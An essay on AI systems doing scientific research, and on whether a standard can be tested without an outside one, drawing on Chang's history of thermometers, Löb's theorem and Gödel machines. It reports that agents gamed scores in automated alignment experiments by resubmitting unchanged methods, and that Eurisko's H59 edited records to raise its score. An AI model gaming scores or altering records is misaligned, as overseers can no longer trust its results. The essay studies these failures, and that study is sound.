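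The evidence is weaker for criteria written in ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues asked models to refine their rubrics repeatedly. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 46.7% to 46.4% and then 45.7%, while Gemini-3-Flash's went from 58.0% to 58.6% and back to 58.2%. The models changed their criteria without improving them, perhaps because rereading a rubric does not show which answers are being scored wrongly. Chen, Wang and Qu point to newer systems in which research agents evolve their own rubrics or the criterion changes along with the agents. They say it is still unclear whether such systems become more reliable or compound their biases. A changed rubric is evidence of correction only if the old one led to bad results and the new one does better on new cases.

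DeepSeekMath-V2 revised its grader several times, but always under the same rubric. One of the rubric's rules is that a proof may not rely on a published result without also proving it. This is sensible in a competition, where a contestant could otherwise cite the answer. But mathematicians routinely build on published theorems in research papers, so many good proofs there would fail under the same rule. The second grader could not correct this, because it checks whether the first grader has followed the rubric.

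## Hypotheses and problem choice in AI-run research

DeepSeekMath-V2 worked on competition problems, so people had already decided what was worth proving. In research, somebody has to choose the problem, form a hypothesis, design a test and judge the result. A program can take over any of these steps while people keep the others.

Adam, a robotic system for studying yeast genes, carried out most of the research steps itself. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, explains that Adam stored biological knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements and gave each hypothesis a probability. It chose experiments to help distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, and revised the probabilities. Suppose one of two genes produces a certain enzyme, each is equally likely to be the one, and Adam removes the first. The yeast will grow poorly 90% of the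 time if that gene produces the enzyme, and 10% of the time if it does not. After one trial with poor growth, the probability that the first gene produces the enzyme rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such cycles. People chose the subject and designed Adam's method of reasoning, but yeast growth could contradict a hypothesis that Adam had rated highly.

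### Hypotheses from language models

Language models can propose hypotheses in far more fields than Adam could, but they usually have no laboratory to test them in. Google's AI co-scientist uses several agents, language models that can use tools and work through many steps. According to King, these agents generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. The ranking may help scientists decide what to test first, but it reflects the models' own judgement, which can be poor. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

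Laboratory experiments are a stronger check. Ding and colleagues list Robin among the systems that have used such experiments to nominate real candidates. Robin's was a drug for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. But Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that people still specified the problem, provided the data and defined success.

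KOSMOS, another AI system, searches the literature, analyses data and proposes hypotheses. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) checked its hypotheses on three problems in radiation biology. They repeated each analysis with thousands of randomly chosen genes or gene sets to see whether the genes KOSMOS chose predicted the outcome better than random ones.

| Hypothesis | Data | Result | Random choices that did as well | Verdict |
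|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA damage genes predict how strongly cells activate the p53 system after radiation | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation activates another group | The same 16 lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
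| Twelve genes predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Ranking accuracy of 0.613, where guessing scores 0.5 | 1.7% | Ambiguous |

The last verdict is ambiguous because Nusrat and Nusrat also measured how much the risk of recurrence rose with the activity of the twelve genes, and 37% of random gene sets did as well as the twelve on that measure.

"Refuted" is too strong a word for the result on the first hypothesis. The researchers counted a result as significant if fewer than 5% of random choices matched it. With only four cell lines, two unrelated rankings will be identical or exactly reversed about one time in 12 (8%), so even a perfect correlation would probably not have counted as significant.

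The support for CDO1 is also weaker than it looks, because Nusrat and Nusrat tested it on the same data KOSMOS analysed. If the data covered 20,000 genes, about 78 of them would match CDO1's correlation, and a system looking for strong correlations would tend to pick one of them. An experiment on new cell lines would be a better test.

A hypothesis can also be true but already known. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found reports of any novelty check for only 38% of them. Asking several models for hypotheses may not produce much variety. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models about a hundred scientific papers and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. They estimated the number of distinct ideas in each group of ten hypotheses, from 1 if all ten were the same to 10 if all were unrelated. For materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9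 ideas, and one from each of ten models counted as 3.6. For biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Some overlap is unavoidable when every hypothesis extends the same paper, and hypotheses from ten human scientists might overlap too.

New proposals often prove impractical. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which independent researchers had made 736 by the time the work was published. A review cited by Bisht and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority of the proposed structures were not new, not feasible to make, or not useful.

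### Projects with a fixed score

Researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme gave agents a larger share of the work but still chose the problems themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) selected ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and three to five tests for each. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then looked for training methods that would reduce the behaviour in a small model.

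Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, described its next method in a short paper, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on each test $b$ as

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these results, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. Results of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method had to improve every test to score at all.

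Chen and colleagues also tested whether this score was a good standard. They hid one more test for each behaviour from the agents, and in all ten cases the top-scoring method improved the model on the hidden one. The selected methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations that Petri, an auditing program, used to provoke it. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, which a developer looking only at the score on that test would have missed.

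For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. The geometric mean also puts a single attempt at a disadvantage, because an idea scores zero if it fails to improve just one of the tests. In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

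The researchers then tested whether more novel ideas would work better. In two extra runs, an agent could try a method only if a language model rated it novel enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas had averaged 36 and 41. Both new winners did at least as well as the earlier ones on the score the agents were optimising. In the Petri conversations, the new method did much better than the earlier one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. A high novelty rating therefore does not guarantee a better method, though two runs are too few to establish how often novelty helps.

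The researchers confirmed that agents had tried to cheat with 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But this time the agent was optimising for the audit, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

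These methods need a measurable target. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that safety research on questions without clear criteria could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. People would then wrongly trust the system that the research was supposed to make safe.

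### Projects without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions that had no fixed score. Both came from unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving inputs unlike its training data. The papers' authors supplied the questions without suggesting how to answer them. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for running experiments. It chose its own hypotheses, data and tests, and the original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

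The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faults on rented computers and running hundreds of experiments, but the original paper's authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the data model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original paper's authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

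A separate agent reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents writing the papers usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. This could mean the model was better at judging research than doing it, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

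The sample is very small, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same problems appeared.

AI companies have reported more success. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. They add that OpenAI's 81-page technical account of the models omits this contribution.

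The same version of Claude did well in Chen and colleagues' experiments and badly in these. One likely reason is that an agent scored after every half-hour of training can see which of its methods work, while an agent whose paper is called weak in a review still does not know which hypothesis would have been better. The projects also differed in other ways, such as the sharing of results among five agents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

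In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira let agents choose the problems as well. They assigned a topic or a whole field to large groups of agents, most of them running GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. One field was mixed-integer nonlinear programming, a type of optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The researchers gave the agents access to papers and software and told them to keep making original, correct and useful progress. They supplied no scientific ideas and no program for scoring the results.

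Within weeks, the agents produced material for 45 possible papers in five theoretical areas, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments, which nobody has carried out. The researchers describe most of the theoretical results as ordinary advances, though one draft contains a claimed disproof of a published conjecture.

Agents with no memory of the original work reviewed each result, and Lean checked some of the proofs. The agents also built a checker and reported proven bounds for 269 of 289 optimisation problems, but a later audit by agents found that the checker accepted invalid steps. Some of its supposedly exact arithmetic was off by up to two parts in ten billion. The agents repaired the checker, withdrew the claim and eventually certified bounds for 203 problems. The rules of arithmetic and logic gave them grounds for deciding that the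 checker was wrong.

Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific errors in the part of the work they checked, but they had not finished the review or confirmed that the Lean statements match the claims in the drafts. A full review would take one person 159 working days, at three days for each of the 53 papers and programmes.

Additional agents brought in to review the work may all miss the same errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine model judges can be worth only about two independent votes. They suggest that experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted. The sample would have to be fairly large. If 6% of the claims were wrong, a sample of 50 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time.

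In these projects, people still chose the fields, told the agents to prioritize the importance of results over their number, and decided which of the agents' topics to turn into papers. The agents chose their own problems within those limits, but it is not yet known whether they chose well.

### Open problems in mathematics

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still open (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He looked for problems that seemed difficult and whose solutions would interest many people in the field. Epoch AI calls this approach "highly subjective" in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

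An existing library supplied Lean versions of 50 problems. Epoch AI used software to translate the others, and Bloom checked those translations. A program called Comparator accepts a solution only if it proves or disproves exactly the statement that Epoch supplied. This prevents a model from succeeding by changing the problem, but it would not reveal a mistake in the statement itself.

In the first test, five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. By 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of these solutions came from a single release that month of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. The release included Lean proofs as well as papers, so others can check the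 logic by computer.

Epoch also reported its failed attempts, which companies do not always do. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August, it said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether its model solved ten problems out of twelve or out of a thousand.

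Finding out which problems a model can solve may be a large part of the work. According to comments collected by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two already available models later proved one of the ten results in ordinary chat sessions. They may have been able to prove it earlier if anyone had asked. All ten results came with Lean proofs, but none had been peer reviewed when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported them in August.

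A model sometimes replaces the problem it is given with an easier one. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which is that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, all lie on one line. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, compared with about 42% in the best earlier result. The employee had chosen the problem but left all the mathematical choices to Claude, which came up with more than 600 initial ideas. Mathematicians then read and condensed the proof, and a Lean version confirmed its steps.

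It can also be hard to tell where a choice of problem came from. In September, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had spent 88 hours proving that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been using AI on closely related problems, says OpenAI began its run after hearing of his progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his conversations with its coding agent. Even if OpenAI is right, its agents did not necessarily choose the problem, which has been one of the most famous in mathematics for decades.

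### The argument over autonomous discovery

Bisht and colleagues argue that today's research agents are useful collaborators but are not built to make discoveries in the natural sciences on their own. One main reason they give is that people have usually chosen the problem before an agent starts work. The table shows how far this is true of the projects described above.

| Project | Choosing the problem | Forming the hypothesis or method | Testing it | Judging the result |
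|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | People chose yeast genetics | Adam | Adam, with laboratory robots | Adam, from the yeast's growth |
| KOSMOS | People | KOSMOS | KOSMOS, then Nusrat and Nusrat | Nusrat and Nusrat |
| Agents reducing bad behaviour | People | Agents | Agents did the training; people chose the tests | Programs and language models |
| Open-ended AI research | Authors of the original papers | Agents | Agents | The same authors |
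| Agent swarms | People chose the field, agents the problem | Agents | Agents | Agents, Lean for some proofs, people for a part |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom | Models | Models wrote Lean proofs | Comparator |

Bisht and colleagues use the search for better battery materials as an example. A program can look for solid materials that conduct ions well, but battery scientists have to decide whether conductivity is currently the main obstacle, or whether it might matter more to find a material that factories can produce cheaply. Researchers who want to use AI may choose conductivity because it is easier to calculate. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%.

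They also argue that language models learn from published papers, which rarely describe failed experiments. A chemist may know that a promising reaction never works in practice, but the model has no record of it. Agents may also learn too little from failures in their own work. In an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs that Bisht and colleagues cite, agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

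King is much more optimistic. He argues that machines can carry out the separate parts of science and that the remaining difficulty is combining them. Adam is evidence for his view, since it revised its hypotheses after physical experiments long before language models could write a research paper. But Adam worked within a narrow subject that people had chosen, and King acknowledges that people are still better at identifying questions that are important and not just manageable. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only one had an externally validated check inside its research loop, and it was an older system that did not use a language model.

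Gusev and Bernal Neira offer a more direct reply, because their agents did choose problems. They also argue that a limitation measured on one model may not apply to the next. Bisht and colleagues themselves cite a finding that supports this argument. The choice of language model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success, while the surrounding software accounted for 1.5%. This is a good reason to doubt that better software alone will solve the problem, but better models might.

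However, the swarms succeeded mostly where a proof or calculation can settle the answer. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument because a proof assistant can find an error within seconds, whereas making a new material can take months and the result may still be hard to interpret. In catalysis, the one area where the swarms' ideas depended on new laboratory work, the agents produced only proposals. The swarms therefore show that agents can find their own problems in theoretical fields, but they do not yet answer the objection about experimental science.

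Neither side has measured whether agents choose important problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest comparing judgements of importance with later outcomes, such as whether other researchers use or replicate a result. The swarms' papers are too recent for that comparison.

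## Can a standard be tested without an outside standard?

Later use by other researchers is a doubtful standard of importance, since researchers also take up fashionable methods that lead nowhere. A historian could test this standard against the opinions of leading scientists fifty years later, but would then need a reason to trust those opinions. Each test of a standard seems to rely on another standard that nobody has tested.

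### The regress

Philosophers call this question the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces it to *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. To pick out true beliefs, a person needs a criterion, but to know that the criterion works, she must already know that the beliefs it picks out are true. If she defends it with a second criterion, the second needs support too, and if she uses the criterion to defend itself, she argues in a circle.

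In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) found every possible solution to that problem unappealing. A person can start from particular beliefs, such as that she has two hands, and look for a criterion that fits them. Or she can start from a criterion, such as trusting only her senses, and give up any belief that fails it. A sceptic will ask what entitles her to either starting point.

The kilogram shows how far a standard can be tested without an outside standard. A grocer checks his scales with a brass weight, and an inspector checks the brass weight against a better one. Until 2019 this chain ended at a metal cylinder near Paris, whose mass was one kilogram by definition, so no measurement could show that it weighed more or less than a kilogram. But when scientists compared the cylinder with its official copies over about a century, they found that the masses had drifted apart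 by some 50 millionths of a gram. They could not tell whether the cylinder or the copies had changed, but they had a good reason to look for a better standard.

Because of this regress, neither people nor machines can validate every standard by testing it against another. They can still find out that a particular standard is unreliable.

### Wittgenstein's diary and newspapers

Another argument is that people cannot meaningfully call a standard right or wrong if they have nothing independent to compare it with. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines keeping a diary of a sensation. He writes "S" on each day he has it, and gives "S" its meaning only by concentrating on the sensation. If he writes "S" on Monday and again on Thursday, he cannot tell whether the two sensations are the same or only seem the same. He concludes that "whatever is going to seem right to me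 is right", so the word "right" has no use here.

*Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* sets out the reasoning in three steps: any language needs a difference between being right and seeming right; a language that only one person could understand has no such difference; so no such language can exist. Philosophers disagree about nearly every part of the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, some early critics thought the argument rested on doubts about memory, which would make public language impossible as well. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, gives three interpretations and thinks none succeeds.

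Other people can read an AI system's rubrics and records, so the argument does not apply to them directly. Wittgenstein's second example is more relevant. A traveller is unsure whether he has remembered the time of a train correctly, so he pictures the timetable page. Wittgenstein objects that the remembered page cannot confirm the time if there were no way to test his memory of the page. It would be like buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its report is true.

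Every copy of a newspaper repeats its reporter's mistake, much as a model's samples can share an error. A rival paper would be a better check if it had sent its own reporter than if both papers had bought the story from the same agency. The traveller could also check the remembered departure time at the station. Wittgenstein's objection concerns a memory that nothing could test, so it no longer applies once a test is available, even if the traveller never uses it.

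Wittgenstein later imagines that the diary's writer uses an instrument and finds that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S". The writer can then tell that it is rising without measuring it, and Wittgenstein adds that it no longer matters whether he has recognised the sensation correctly. Similarly, it may be enough for an AI system's private labels to lead to predictions that somebody can check.

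### What a formal system cannot prove about itself

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem sets a stricter limit for formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a program can apply. A system is consistent if it cannot prove both a statement and its negation. The theorem shows that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem extends this to trust in particular proofs. Write $\Box P$ for "this system can prove $P$". The theorem is that, for any statement $P$,

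$$\text{if the system proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then it proves } P.$$

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if this system can prove the conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can already prove the conjecture itself, even though the statement looks harmless.

Gödel's result follows when $P$ is the false statement $0 = 1$. If the system could prove its own consistency, it could prove that it cannot prove $0 = 1$, and therefore that $\Box P \rightarrow P$. By Löb's theorem it would then prove $0 = 1$, so it would be inconsistent.

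Suppose a program that rewrites itself may install a successor only after proving that everything the successor proves will be true. If both use the same axioms and those axioms are consistent, the program can never give that proof. A system with stronger axioms might give it, but someone could then ask for a proof that the stronger system is consistent. A system's proof of its own consistency would not be good evidence, since in ordinary logic an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent.

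The theorems do not prevent a system from revealing its own faults. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's axioms for logic. The axioms implied that there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, but such a set would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. A program given only Frege's axioms could have derived the same contradiction without a stronger system to judge by. The contradiction would have shown that at least one axiom was wrong, though not which one.

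The theorems are also about proof, whereas most standards depend on evidence. A doctor cannot prove that her diagnoses are reliable, but she can count how many later turn out wrong.

### A machine that can rewrite everything

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite all its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with a routine for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the computer, the initial software, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function $u$. A typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

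$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \,\Big|\, s, Env\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine at time $t$, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. The average is over the possible ways the environment may respond, given by $\mu$. The machine searches through possible rewrites until it can prove that

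$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the present program}).$$

It then switches to the rewrite. If it kept its present program, it might find a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting.

The machine can even change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better by the old one. Suppose a designer wants a robot to put library books on the right shelves, but mistakenly defines utility as the number of books shelved. The robot shelves 100 books an hour, many of them in the wrong place. Switching to a function that counted only correctly placed books would slow it to 60. That is a loss of 40 books an hour by the old function, so the robot would keep the mistaken function and look for ways to shelve more books.

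Schmidhuber's proof that the rewrites are optimal assumes that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's theorem the machine cannot prove this from the axioms themselves. The machine must also ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. This does not worry Schmidhuber, because he thinks people could not do much in such cases either. But people often adopt a change without proof and reverse it if the results are bad.

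One of Schmidhuber's earlier methods, the success-story algorithm, also tested a learner's changes to itself by reward. From time to time it undid those changes unless the learner had since collected reward faster than before. He considers this method much less powerful in theory than the Gödel machine, but it could detect from experience that a change had been a mistake, as long as the mistake affected the reward.

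### Rules and judgements that correct each other

Arguments that standards can be tested without a final authority often start with an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath. He compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. The sailors can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they can never take the whole ship apart in a dry dock.

Nelson Goodman described a similar process for logic in 1955. People reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change, and they change a rule if it permits an inference they are unwilling to accept. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and called the result reflective equilibrium. For example, someone may believe that the right act is always the one that makes people happiest overall, and then realise that this could justify punishing an innocent man to calm a mob. She can revise the principle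 or decide that her reaction to the case was mistaken. The human graders whose criteria drifted as they read more answers were making adjustments of this kind.

Rules and judgements can agree and both be wrong. A consistent bigot's principles may fit all his judgements. A language model that could revise both its rubric and its verdicts might reach agreement most easily by making both more lenient. Something has to make agreement harder to reach, as happened in the history of the thermometer.

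### How Regnault compared thermometers

*How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) summarises the philosopher Hasok Chang's account in his book *Inventing Temperature*. Early scientists had no trusted thermometer to compare others with. Even the boiling point of water was unreliable as a reference. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Scientists eventually used steam at a standard pressure instead.

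Thermometers set to agree at 0°C and 100°C can still disagree in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, gives an example in which a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol one 44°C and a water one 26°C. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, a scientist would already need to know the temperature.

De Luc tried to test thermometers without relying on one he already trusted. He mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water and assumed the mixture's temperature would be exactly halfway between the two. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, an accurate thermometer should have read 40. Mercury came closest, at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7. But the method works only if each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, which John Dalton disputed.

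In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault asked the easier question of whether two thermometers of the same type give the same reading in the same conditions, as they should if that type measures temperature. He made mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass. The table shows their readings in °C, with an air thermometer for reference.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference between the mercury readings |
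|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Regnault also compared air thermometers containing air at different densities. Up to about 340°C, their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. He concluded that above 100°C only the air thermometer deserved confidence.

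Regnault chose to vary something that should have made no difference to the readings, such as the kind of glass, but the physical properties of the materials determined whether it did. He also had not adjusted the thermometers to agree at high temperatures. If he had redrawn the scale on one tube to match the other at 350°C, their agreement there would not have counted as evidence. Training a model to agree with its own samples has much the same effect as redrawing the scale.

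The disagreement between mercury thermometers was stronger evidence than the agreement between air thermometers. If air expands unevenly, all air thermometers may share the error, so their agreement does not rule it out. The NYU slides point out that Regnault did not establish that air expands evenly. His test might also have been inconclusive, for example if several types of thermometer had each been consistent but had disagreed with one another.

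Regnault still assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time, which Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify. But this is much less to assume than a true temperature scale, and people who disagreed about thermometers could all accept it. Regnault also used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers, to correct for the air in the connecting tubes. Any error this caused was small, because the tubes held little air and mercury was fairly reliable at low temperatures.

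Chang calls this way of making progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start with an imperfect standard, use it to make a better one, and then correct the first against the second. Claude Pouillet estimated the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical instrument, and the results were close to −40°C. This was better evidence than agreement among air thermometers alone, because instruments that work in different ways are less likely to share an error. Later, William Thomson defined temperature through the theory of heat, and *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits experiments by Thomson and James Joule with showing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with that definition in practice.

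### Inherited standards

People, like machines, do not choose their first standards. Evolution gave them hunger and pain, and their parents and teachers taught them what counts as a good argument. If no one could test a standard they got from outside, people could not test theirs either. So the outside origin of a machine's standards does not by itself show that the machine cannot test them.

This parity argument removes an objection, but it does not show that any machine has successfully tested its own standards. People can discover that their standards are mistaken when a bridge falls, food runs out, or neighbours with a different upbringing disagree with them. Copies of one language model share the same training, so a thousand of them may provide little more criticism than one. Developers could reduce this difference by giving a system laboratory equipment or critics that were built differently.

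The physicist David Deutsch thinks that a general intelligence must do more than test the standards it inherits. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) describes objectives as ideas that a thinker creates and improves while seeking understanding. A chess program looks for moves that lead to a win, but a general intelligence could also choose the most interesting move, invent a new game or refuse to play. Deutsch concludes that it must choose its ideas by its own criteria and objectives. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that preventing a program from breaking predetermined constraints would remove its creativity.

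Deutsch also rejects the usual way of building AI, which is to define a testable objective and train a program to meet it. He asks the reader to imagine a school that teaches disobedience and tests pupils on it, so that any pupil who passes has done as she was told.

One reply is that a program could easily change its criteria, even at random, without becoming more intelligent. The old criterion must have failed in some way that the program can recognise. Deutsch could answer that the program recognises the failure by using its other ideas to criticise the criterion, as Neurath's sailors stand on some planks while they replace others. But then most of its criteria have to stay in place at any given time, and a program that began with criteria from its designers could do the same. The Gödel machine does not meet Deutsch's demand, because it always judges a new utility function by the old one.

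His position also makes failure hard to recognise. He says that people could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing in that time. A machine that never questioned its objectives might likewise be able to question them. However, his exam example is an argument against training a program to pass a test. Researchers could still watch what a program does with a faulty standard if they had not trained it for that situation.

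### A test that both sides could accept

Suppose researchers ask 20 agents to develop a battery that lasts for years, and give each agent a standard for comparing designs. Ten agents get a sound standard, which measures capacity after many charges, and the other ten get a faulty one, which measures capacity only on the first charge. The researchers don't tell the agents that some standards are faulty. Before starting, each agent writes down what results would lead it to change its standard.

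The agents must not be able to alter the measurements or the records of them, since Eurisko's H59 raised its own score by editing records. They also need at least two methods of measurement whose errors have different causes. At the end, researchers build new batteries and check whether each revised standard predicts their lifetimes better than the original. The batteries must be new because an agent could otherwise fit its standard to results it had already seen.

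If agents revised eight of the ten faulty standards but only one of the ten sound ones, they would probably be detecting faults. If they revised seven of the sound ones instead of one, they would mostly be changing standards regardless of quality.

Someone persuaded by the regress could accept this test because the batteries' lifetimes do not depend on the agents' opinions. A defender of the parity argument could accept it because human researchers could take the same test, which would show how often people notice such faults. Neither has to claim that the final measurements are beyond doubt.

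Deutsch would probably object that people chose the purpose, so the agents could only correct the means. An agent that decided batteries were not worth its time would count as a failure. If Reichenbach was right that final purposes are neither true nor false, no measurement could settle whether the agent had chosen well. Judges would have to assess its reasons, as they would with a chemist who gave up batteries to study something else.
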